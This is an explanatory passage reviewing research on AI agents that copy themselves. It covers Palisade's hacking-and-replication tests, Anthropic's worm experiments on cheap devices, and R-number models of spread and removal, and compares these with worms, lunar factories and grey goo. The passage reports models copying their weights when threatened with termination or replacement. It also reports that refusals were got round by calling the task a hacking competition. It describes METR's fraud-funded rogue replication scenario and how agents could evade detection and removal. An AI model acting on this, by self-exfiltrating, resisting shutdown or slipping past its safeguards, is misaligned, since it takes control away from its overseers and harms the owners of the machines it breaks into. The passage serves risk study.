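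AISI does not claim that a model that passed every component test could replicate from start to finish. Failures accumulate, so an agent with an even chance at each of four steps gets through all four about 6% of the time. It also has to keep track of a long job, which short separate tasks don't test. The component scores are more useful for tracking progress, which has been fast. Air and colleagues cite AISI figures in which measured capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

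### Copying without an instruction

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a September 2025 paper by Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao, examined whether AI agents replicate without being told to. The researchers gave 21 models ordinary administrative jobs, such as balancing the load on an online service, on a computer cluster where an agent could start more copies of itself. They then added pressure, such as a threat to terminate the agent. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies than the job required.

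This is better evidence about propensity than the Fudan trials, but an agent that starts twelve copies when five would do may be bad at estimating load rather than trying to protect itself. The cluster was also meant for starting copies, so the agents crossed no security boundary. The February 2026 edition of the Shanghai risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), treats self-replication as a separate risk, alongside scheming and uncontrolled AI research.

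Other experiments gave models a stronger reason to copy themselves. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

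The researchers designed these situations to bring out such behaviour. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as capability rose. So some models will try to copy themselves under certain pressures, but nobody knows how often those pressures arise in ordinary use.

### Palisade's end-to-end test

Air and colleagues published their study in May 2026 for Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California. They believe it is the first in which an AI model broke into a machine and copied itself there in full. The basic test used one server divided into two containers, sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers. The agent ran in one container, and a website with a single planted weakness ran in the other. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the second container and set up a copy of the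 model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed the largest of the Qwen models instead. The highest scores in the study therefore measure how well an agent can break into a machine and install another developer's model on it, which is not strictly self-replication.

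| Agent | Model copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
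| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

In the Qwen names, the number after the hyphen is the model's size in billions of parameters. Palisade's main success rates exclude runs in which the agent refused, which makes sense for a measure of capability. Excluding them makes a large difference for some models, since GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124. Refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation.

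The rapid improvement in the Claude models came mainly from better routine system administration, not from better hacking. All three models took full control of the target in at least 97% of the runs they did not refuse. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of its 37 runs and started the software in 26, but only 6 of the copies responded. With Opus 4.6, 34 copies started and 29 responded. Developers want system administration skills in any coding agent and are unlikely to hold them back.

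Palisade also notes that Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, matched GPT-5.4 at 33%, but the tests differed. GPT-5.4 had to move and start a 122-billion-parameter model with about 119 gigabytes of weights, while the smaller Qwen model copied only itself. The Qwen agents also handed the second half of the task to a fresh agent, so they were less likely to run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. With only 36 and 48 runs, either true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

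### The chain of copies

Copies can keep spreading only if each one can make the next. Air and colleagues first tested this with the largest Qwen model by saving the state of a target after a successful run and using it as the starting point for another attack. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% for the first hop, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. An agent with one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in 900 tries, but one that could retry after a failure would do much better.

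The later copies took control of the target in well over 90% of runs at the second and third hops, compared with 64% for the first hop. The targets differed, so the higher rate does not show that the copies had become better at breaking in. Most of the failures came afterwards, in handing over the job, transferring the weights and getting the new copy to answer. A copy has the same weights as its parent but has to work with the software setup its parent left.

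The researchers then ran a chain without saved states on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one prompt, which contained no attack code and no information about the later targets. The agent broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy with the same prompt. Each new copy did the same to the next machine until the chain reached the fourth. Each target had a different planted weakness. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. If each hop had the 33% success rate of the basic test, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. One completed chain proves that this kind of replication is possible but is little evidence of how reliable it would be.

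### Weak targets and large files

Palisade made its targets easy. Each had one simple weakness and none of the protections a company would normally add, such as a web application firewall or an intrusion detection system. Someone who broke into the website could also read the login details for the whole machine, which is rare in practice. The prompt named the target, whereas an agent on the open internet would have to find a reachable, vulnerable machine with enough GPU memory to run the model. Air and colleagues did not test this search, which they consider probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

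Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in comments reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He said the results might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He thought Palisade was probably the first to show a model exploiting weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server, but noted that malware has copied itself between computers for decades. He also doubted that a large model could spread unnoticed, because it would have to send about 100 gigabytes over the network for each machine it entered.

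Air and colleagues had anticipated part of O'Reilly's objection. The organisations with suitable GPUs are those that work with AI, where transfers of large model files are ordinary. The agents also used several transfer methods, and in a minority of runs they chose to download the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the median covers intruders who tried to hide, and a program that moves 100 gigabytes and then occupies an expensive processor is much easier to spot. O'Reilly's objection seems right for an ordinary office network and less convincing for a poorly monitored AI company.

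Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, went further, telling *The Guardian* that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". His warning omits a difficult step for a leading commercial model, which would have to obtain its own weights from a company that guards them, then find machines powerful enough to run them. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the realistic near-term problem was criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. Palisade treats people deliberately releasing such agents as an equal threat. This would be easier, because the weights and harnesses of the Qwen agents are public, and a suitable processor for the smaller ones costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

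### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a post titled *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might within a year be able to take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. In the post, Anthropic tried to explain how that could begin, considering small models that spread among poorly secured household devices, which are numerous but lack data-centre processors.

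Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three tests:

- **Unfamiliar hardware.** Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to server processors. It succeeded on eight.
- **Pooled devices.** The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter Google model, Gemma4-26B, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.
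- **Spreading through a network.** Eight rented cloud machines imitated Android devices, each with a management interface deliberately left open. An agent had to move from one to the next and install a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

The small models spread across the test network only under GLM-5.2's direction, although some news reports gave the impression that they had done so by themselves. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without that direction, even though the small models could ask a larger one for help. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. Its weights take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model roughly a hundredth of its size. Switching off that one server would have stopped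 the spread.

In Anthropic's experiments, the models that could do the job therefore did not fit on the devices. Even a model that fit would be very slow. At 0.39 tokens a second, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and an agent working by trial and error may need many such replies. Anthropic estimates that parts of the process could take days on weak hardware, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

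This is compatible with Palisade's finding that a model with 27 billion parameters could copy itself, because Palisade's agent worked under easier conditions. It ran on a data-centre processor and needed to set up only one copy at a time, on an equally powerful machine. Anthropic's test required eight installations in sequence on much more limited devices.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic projected that if small models (up to about 30 billion parameters) keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach the necessary capability by the end of 2026, and that small self-replicating models might be possible soon afterwards. Palisade's results offer some independent support for the trend. Between two versions of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of runs in which the agent took control of the target rose from 36% to 81%, and the share that ended with a working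 copy rose from 0% to 13%. Those runs still used a data-centre processor, and better models would not remove the speed limits of weaker hardware such as a TV box.

In the post, Anthropic also predicted a future "awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company describing this as a prediction beyond its experiments. Anthropic also suggested that later systems might break into data centres for more computing power, but had not tested this.

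Security experts disagreed about how seriously to take Anthropic's post. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. He called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). Anthropic sells AI systems, and warnings about their power can serve as advertising. That is a reason to check its forecast more carefully than its measurements, which other researchers can repeat with the same public models.

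Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned, though he acknowledged that the tests were run under controlled conditions. An ordinary worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, has a fixed set of methods, so it stops spreading once people repair the weaknesses it uses. Li worried about a worm that could improvise new ways to break in and that ran on many devices, with no central service to shut down. Later in October, Bonifacic (2026) took a view closer to Martin's in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considering the threat less novel than it seems.

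Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treated the post as a hypothetical. She thought it made sense to consider the possibility after three months of revelations about AI agents out of control, but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Her position fits the evidence best, because in both Palisade's and Anthropic's tests the agents were following instructions and the researchers had put weaknesses in the targets. No one has released such an agent on the open internet, so nobody has measured how many suitable machines it would find or how long its copies would last. Anthropic sees one advantage for defenders. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains that a worm of this kind has to choose between speed and stealth, because files of several gigabytes arriving at a household device leave a noticeable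 trace.

### Notes passed from copy to copy

Copies with identical weights do not evolve, but an agent can also pass on notes, prompts and code, which could all supply heritable variation without anyone retraining the model. In another of Anthropic's tests, instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances. Their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, which compares this to Lamarckian inheritance. Palisade's copies also differed in how their parents had configured the software, though Palisade did not test whether such differences persisted over several hops.

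The rise from 45% to 84% is still not evidence of natural selection, which would require agents with better notes to leave more copies than agents with worse ones. The later instances may have done better because they had more advice to read, and a shared notebook that no agent copied could have had the same effect.

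## What decides whether self-replicating machines spread or die out

A machine that can copy itself may still die out. Its numbers grow only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before it breaks down, runs out of money or is deleted. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to diseases and call the average number of new cases that each case causes the reproduction number, *R*. For machines that copy themselves at a steady pace,

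*R* = average life of a copy / average time between copies.

Suppose each copy makes another every 5 days and lasts 4 days on average. *R* is 4/5 = 0.8, so the population eventually dies out. A hundred copies would make 80 more, those would make 64, and so on, for a total of about 500 including the first hundred. If copies instead last 10 days on average, *R* is 2. Each day the population gains a fifth of its number and loses a tenth, so it grows by about 10% a day and doubles about every 7 days. In ten weeks it would be about a thousand times larger.

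Luck matters while there are few copies. If a copy faces the same risk of removal every day, a lineage that starts from one copy dies out with probability 1/*R*. At *R* = 2, half of all such lineages die out, most often because the first copy is removed before it makes another. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lineages die out is about one in a thousand.

Defenders can therefore make the copies die out without finding them all at once. If each copy takes 5 days to make another, defenders only need to keep the average lifespan of a copy below 5 days. Growth also slows as free machines run out. Once copies occupy half of the suitable machines, about half of all attempts to find a free one fail, and an *R* of 2 falls to 1.

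### What an AI agent needs to keep going

Researchers have measured only some of the quantities that determine *R* for AI agents. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves, and companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Estimating *R* also requires the time an agent takes to find a suitable machine. Leaving that out and dividing 10 days by one hour gives a meaningless *R* of 240. If the search took two weeks on average, *R* would be about 0.7.

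A model's size affects how easily it can spread. Few machines can run a large model, and it takes a long time to send. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the 119 gigabytes of the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests would take more than two and a half hours. A small model travels faster and fits on more machines, but it is worse at setting up the next copy.

Each copy also needs computing power for as long as it runs, and someone has to pay for it. Suppose a copy rents a processor for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and earns $60 a day. It saves $24 a day, so after 5 days it has $120, enough to run a second copy for a little over three days while that copy starts earning. If its income fell below $36 a day, it would stop when its savings ran out, even if nobody tried to shut it down. An agent that steals computing power avoids the bill but gives the owner a reason to remove it. Criminals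 already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, so it is at least possible for software to run on stolen computing power.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR described a scenario in which agents obtain a model's weights, earn money, buy or rent processors, and spread across many small, hidden computing clusters that the authorities would struggle to shut down. METR's main example of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a company's staff or suppliers to redirect payments. It estimated that a 5% share of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a scale equivalent to thousands or millions of human workers.

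The lower end of that range is easier to believe. At $1.50 an hour, $300 million a year would pay for about 23,000 processors. A million processors would cost about $13 billion a year, while American victims of this fraud reported losses of $2.9 billion to the FBI in 2023. One processor can serve several agents at once, and agents might find other income. But copies that use the same fraud compete for the same victims, so each new copy would tend to reduce what the others earn. METR's analysis shows that no step in the scenario is obviously impossible, but it doesn't show that *R* would be above 1.

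### A threshold for cooperating agents

These calculations treat each agent as working alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow an idea from ecology to ask what happens if agents help one another. In 1932 Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer in harmful water than a goldfish by itself. In some species, individuals depend on each other so much that a small population shrinks where a larger one would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

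Each unit counted in the model is an active AI system that can help add more units. A copied weights file counts only once it is running and able to contribute, and a controller and its subagents count as one unit. New units can be new copies or existing agents that join in, as many of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Suppose that in each round, lasting a time *τ*, the population loses a fraction *μ* of its *N* units. If units work alone, each succeeds with probability *q*, and each success adds *κ* units on average. Then

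*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κq* − *μ*).

A population of any size grows if *q* is above *μ*/*κ*. This is the earlier growth rule with *R* = *κq*/*μ*.

If the units cooperate, they make one joint attempt per round, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*) and adds *κN* units:

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κp*(*N*) − *μ*).

The break-even probability is still *μ*/*κ*, but the chance of success now depends on the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work and rescues the same fraction of the attempts that would otherwise fail. If *N* units do *N* times as much useful work as one, this gives

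*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)(*N*/*N*<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−*β*</sup>,

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate of a group of size *N*<sub>ref</sub> that somebody has tested, and *β*, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra units help. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to the break-even probability *p*<sub>crit</sub> gives the critical population:

*N*<sub>crit</sub> = *N*<sub>ref</sub> × ((1 − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>crit</sub>))<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

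In their illustration, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The break-even probability is 20% and *β* is 0.035, so doubling the group raises its success rate by only about two percentage points. Even so, a large enough group grows:

| Units | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Additions per loss (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 1.00 |
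| 1,000 | 22.1% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1.41 |

The individual agents are equally capable in every row. A laboratory that tested only 16 of them would see the population shrink and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any population size.

The critical population of 463 is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs and is not a forecast. If defenders removed units 50% faster, the break-even probability would rise to 30% and the critical population to about 21,000. The critical population also depends heavily on *β*. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and got values of *β* from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With the other inputs unchanged, the critical population would range from about 90 to 1,800. Each fit uses only three group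 sizes, and the benchmark does not test whether agents can add others to their population.

Coordination could also get harder as a group grows. In one variant of the model, a shared bottleneck limits the group's useful work, so a population of any size can't grow unless *β* is high enough. In another, agents increasingly interfere with each other, and the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 units.

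The assumption that a success adds units in proportion to the population is more doubtful. It is reasonable for a discovery that every agent can then use, such as a weakness found on thousands of machines, but not for a stolen account that can run only ten agents, however many helped to steal it. If each success adds only a fixed number of agents, a larger population needs more successes just to replace its losses. Another assumption is that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, though Crawley and Tanaka note that the loss rate could vary with size.

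They do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. Their better-supported point is that testing lags behind the number of agents that can run together. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of no more than 16.

### Computer worms

Computer worms are the only self-replicating machines that have spread widely without permission, and the fastest worms have spread far faster than any AI agent could at present. David Moore and colleagues found that Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in July 2001. They also found that Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first in January 2003, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

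Slammer could do this because it was only 376 bytes long. A connection of 100 megabits a second can send about 30,000 copies of it every second. It also needed no special hardware and could infect any machine with the vulnerable database software. Its growth stopped when it had clogged the networks it used and nearly run out of machines to infect. An AI agent would lack Slammer's small size and its ability to run on ordinary hardware, so the speed of past worms is a poor guide to how fast an agent would spread.

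Worms are better evidence about removal, which has often been slow and incomplete. Conficker appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers. Security companies and internet authorities worked together to cut it off from the people controlling it, but hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it years later. Many owners had not noticed the infection, so they had no reason to remove it.

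WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, had an off switch. It first tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. In May 2017 the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address, which halted the outbreak. In 2019 the security firm Sophos reported that WannaCry was still trying to infect Sophos customers' computers millions of times a month. Sophos examined more than 2,700 of the variants in circulation. All of them bypassed the off switch and had a broken file-encryption component.

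Selection acted here by removing variants. Versions with a working off switch stopped spreading, and versions that encrypted files attracted attention, so the variants that lasted were hard to switch off and easy to overlook. People probably made the crucial changes, perhaps by crudely editing the file, but nobody had to intend the final result.

### Does incomplete eradication breed resistance?

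In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that any control of evolving AI that is not completely effective will select for the ability to get around it, just as widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistant bacteria.

The growth rule shows how this could happen. Suppose 10,000 agents each make a copy every 5 days, and a new detection program cuts their average life to 4 days. Ten of them have a heritable trait that makes them harder to detect, so they last 10 days on average. After 30 days the total has fallen to about 2,400, and the program seems to be working. After 60 days there are about 4,500 agents, nine-tenths of them resistant. After 90 days there are about 81,000.

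Eradication requires pushing every variant below *R* = 1. This is difficult, but it does not require catching every copy, so the claim that control must be completely effective is too strong. If the resistant agents lasted 4.5 days instead of 10, their *R* would be 0.9 and both types would die out, though the resistant type would make up a growing share of the survivors. Vaccination ended smallpox without reaching everybody. Doctors similarly treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a bacterium that resists one will probably still die from another.

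Resistance to removal also requires heritable differences between agents. Agents with identical weights and software share their weaknesses, so a method that finds one should find the rest. They could still differ in the notes and settings they pass on, as some agents did in tests of self-replication, but nobody has shown that such differences help copies avoid removal.

Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing without human control would probably be very hard to stamp out, but he doubts that this would be a catastrophe. He thinks the closest comparison is computer viruses, some of which already alter their own code to avoid detection. A new virus gains an advantage until defenders update their protection, and after decades neither side has won permanently. He expects docile AI systems to help hunt down the uncontrolled ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.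 He thinks an AI could win before anyone responded only if it improved itself extremely quickly, which he finds very implausible.

The history of malware supports the expectation of an arms race, although some attacks have been expensive. The White House estimated that NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. Malware is a less reliable guide to how capable agents would behave, because it does not devise new methods of attack by itself. People do that, and it takes them days or months. Viruses that alter their own code mostly change their appearance and keep the same method. An agent that could find a new way into a network while being blocked from the old one would shorten the time between new methods, which defenders have relied on.

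Other differences favour the defenders. An agent is much harder to hide than a virus because it needs far more storage and computing power. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but this helps only if their AI reliably follows instructions and is about as capable as the agents it is hunting. No worm has ever been more resourceful than the people trying to stop it, so we can't infer from decades of malware what would happen if one were.

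The point about parasites is only partly reassuring, because a parasite that spares its host can still do it great harm, and some species have exterminated others. Boudry acknowledges that humans hunted several large animals to extinction, but argues that uncontrolled AI systems, unlike those humans, would face domesticated AI rivals of similar intelligence.

### A factory on the Moon

Physical machines usually take much longer to copy themselves, because they have to build each copy from raw materials. In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA designed a lunar factory that would build more factories. It was a practical version of von Neumann's machine, but without a reservoir of parts to draw on. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the design.

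A spacecraft would land a 100-ton seed on the Moon. Paving robots would melt soil into floor slabs, and mining robots would dig up more soil and carry it to the processing equipment. Under a roof of solar cells, the factory would extract the elements it needed, make parts from them and assemble the parts into machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the factory a diameter of 120 metres, an initial power supply of 1.7 megawatts and a copying time of one year. If every factory made a copy every year, one seed would become 1,024 factories in ten years.

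The team called its main engineering problem closure, meaning the factory must be able to make everything it consists of. Earlier studies had assumed that a factory could make at most 90% to 96% of its own materials. At 96%, each 100-ton copy would need four tons from Earth, and 1,023 copies would need about 4,100 tons, or 41 times the mass of the original seed. The 1980 design aimed at complete closure of materials and parts, including computer chips. The chip-making plant alone would weigh seven tons. If a factory depended on Earth for even a small amount of some essential part, people could stop its growth by withholding that part, so incomplete closure makes a factory harder to expand but also safer.

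Machines also wear out, but Freitas and Merkle point out that calculations of exponential growth usually assume replicators last forever. If each lunar factory failed after making its second copy, there would be 144 factories after ten years instead of 1,024.

The NASA team also considered how to stop the growth. Each factory could pass on instructions containing a counter that fell by one with every generation and ended replication at zero. An operator on Earth could also cut a factory's main power supply by radio, which is easier than stopping a living thing because a factory generates its power in a few places rather than in every cell. The team was more worried about self-replicating machines weighing between about 100 kilograms and ten tons, which might become too numerous to control directly. It suggested using predator machines to dismantle the surplus. The team thought a steadily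 growing number of predators could contain an exponentially growing population if they destroyed machines much faster than the machines multiplied. The predators would have to start early, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any steady increase.

In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed the missing security update. But Welchia's own traffic overloaded many networks.

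None of the team's controls would be reliable if the machines could alter themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath report that the team asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch. It concluded that such a machine would need the ability to form new concepts, inspect itself, write programs and rebuild its own parts, but did not establish whether these abilities would be enough. The team also foresaw selection among the machines, because a factory that neglected its other work to copy itself might soon have the most descendants.

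### Grey goo

The best-known fear about physical replicators is the grey goo problem. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines the size of bacteria that could assemble products molecule by molecule. He warned that tough, omnivorous replicators of this kind might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) guessed that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. He calculated that if nothing slowed replication, one replicator and its copies could turn all the carbon in living things into replicators in a little over two hours.

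Travel time and shortages of materials would slow the spread of self-replicating machines. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take more than three weeks to reach the opposite side of the Earth, although someone could avoid most of this delay by releasing them at many sites. Existing designs for molecular machines also contain much more sulphur than living things do, and collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

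Heat sets a stricter limit, because the energy used to break down living material and rebuild it ends up as waste heat. Freitas assumed about 100 million joules for each kilogram of replicators. He then calculated how quickly the last doubling, from half of the biosphere to all of it, could happen without heating the Earth's surface above a given temperature. His simplified model of the Earth leaves out the greenhouse effect and starts at 8°C.

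| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 100°C | 12 days |

Replicators that consumed the world's biomass in days would boil the water in it. Those that kept the warming to about 4°C would need roughly 20 months, and Freitas thought satellites and other instruments would detect them well before they finished. Very slow replicators would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which he estimated would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year.

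These limits depend heavily on the energy figure. Drexler had suggested that an extremely efficient process might need a thousandth of that energy, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Nobody knew how to achieve such efficiency. Early detection would help only if someone had a defence ready. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats Freitas's conclusion that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected in 2000 that a defence able to destroy such replicators everywhere might itself attack the biosphere.

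A different reply is that nobody needs to build free-living replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued this and proposed a fixed factory that assembles products from chemicals people supply. It could make parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but it could not move about, live on natural materials or mutate in small steps. In the growth rule, its *R* would fall to zero as soon as people stopped supplying chemicals. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler added that systems which do not replicate themselves are also simpler and more efficient, and complained that fears of grey goo had held back rational debate about nanotechnology.

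Drexler's argument is more reassuring about accidents than about malice. Manufacturers would have no reason to build a machine that could survive in the wild, and such a machine would be very difficult to design. Someone who wanted to do harm might still try, so Phoenix and Drexler supported a ban. However, they expected non-replicating weapons to be easier to build and a more pressing problem. Drexler's argument is harder to apply to AI agents, because most of the abilities an agent would need to survive by itself are also commercially useful.

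### Xenobots and evolving robots

The closest anyone has come to making a free-moving physical replicator is a cluster of frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took skin-forming cells from frog embryos and let them grow into round clusters, known as xenobots, that swim by beating tiny hairs. When the researchers put several clusters in a dish of loose cells, the clusters pushed the cells into piles, and the larger piles grew into new swimming clusters. Like von Neumann's machine, the parents built offspring from parts they found, rather than by growing or dividing.

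The round clusters' lineages soon ended, after one generation of offspring in four of five trials and two generations in the fifth. The researchers then used a computer search to find a better shape for the parents. The search produced a ball with a wedge-shaped mouth, like Pac-Man, which collects more cells as it moves. According to the University of Vermont, parents with this shape had four generations of descendants.

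Xenobot offspring tended to be smaller than their parents and therefore built smaller piles, and a pile of fewer than about 50 cells does not become a swimmer. The xenobots also depended on the researchers to supply loose frog cells in every generation, and one that escaped into a pond would find none. Offspring did not inherit the improved shape, because the piles grew into ordinary round clusters. The experiment therefore demonstrated replication without the heritable variation that evolution needs.

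Robots that inherit their designs could evolve, and some engineers are trying to build populations that do. In *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021), Agoston Eiben, Jacintha Ellers and colleagues warn that such robots could multiply out of control, evolve behaviour their makers did not want, or come to dominate people. They grant that these dangers may seem far-fetched now, but want people to consider them before the technology matures.

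Their main precaution, which directly affects the time between copies, is to build new robots in one central facility instead of letting robots reproduce in their own bodies. People could inspect new designs there before building them, and could stop the population from growing by closing the facility. Robots already outside would keep working until they broke down, but they could not replace themselves. Present-day robots already cannot reproduce on their own, because they still need people to assemble them. A software agent needs no such facility, since it can copy itself on any computer with enough memory.

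## Whether AI would evolve towards selfishness

How fast machines copy themselves and how long they last determine whether their numbers grow, but not how they would treat people. Natural selection has produced many animals that fight, steal and deceive for their own benefit, and some researchers expect it to make AI selfish too. Critics reply that people do the selecting, and that most people don't want selfish machines.

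### Competition among developers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken safety measures and leave developers less say over which systems survive, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

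Hendrycks thinks the AI industry already meets Lewontin's three conditions. There are many AI systems and they differ, developers carry features of existing systems over into new ones, and some systems spread more widely than others. AI systems don't have to copy themselves to meet these conditions, because companies copy them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which gives a shorter version of the argument, applies the word "selfish" to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A system can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret would count as selfish, because this reduces human control.

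Hendrycks illustrates the process with an invented story. Companies give their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and constraints, such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can and more, so it generally does better, and other companies do the same. Meanwhile, managers stop checking the agents' work after months without a mistake. They set vaguer tasks and let the agents use bank accounts or hire and fire staff.

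The unscrupulous agent's extra options give it a competitive advantage only where law enforcement leaves misconduct profitable. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $10 million, but detection costs it $50 million. The shortcut is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 20%. Above that, an unscrupulous agent that judged the risk correctly would obey the law and do no better than its law-abiding rival, while one that often misjudged the risk would do worse.

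Natural selection has also produced cooperation. Animals help relatives, who share many of their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from far more capable AI systems. Such systems would not be our relatives and might gain little from our help. He also expects AI to evolve quickly, because several AI generations might pass in a few minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

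### Darwinian spaces

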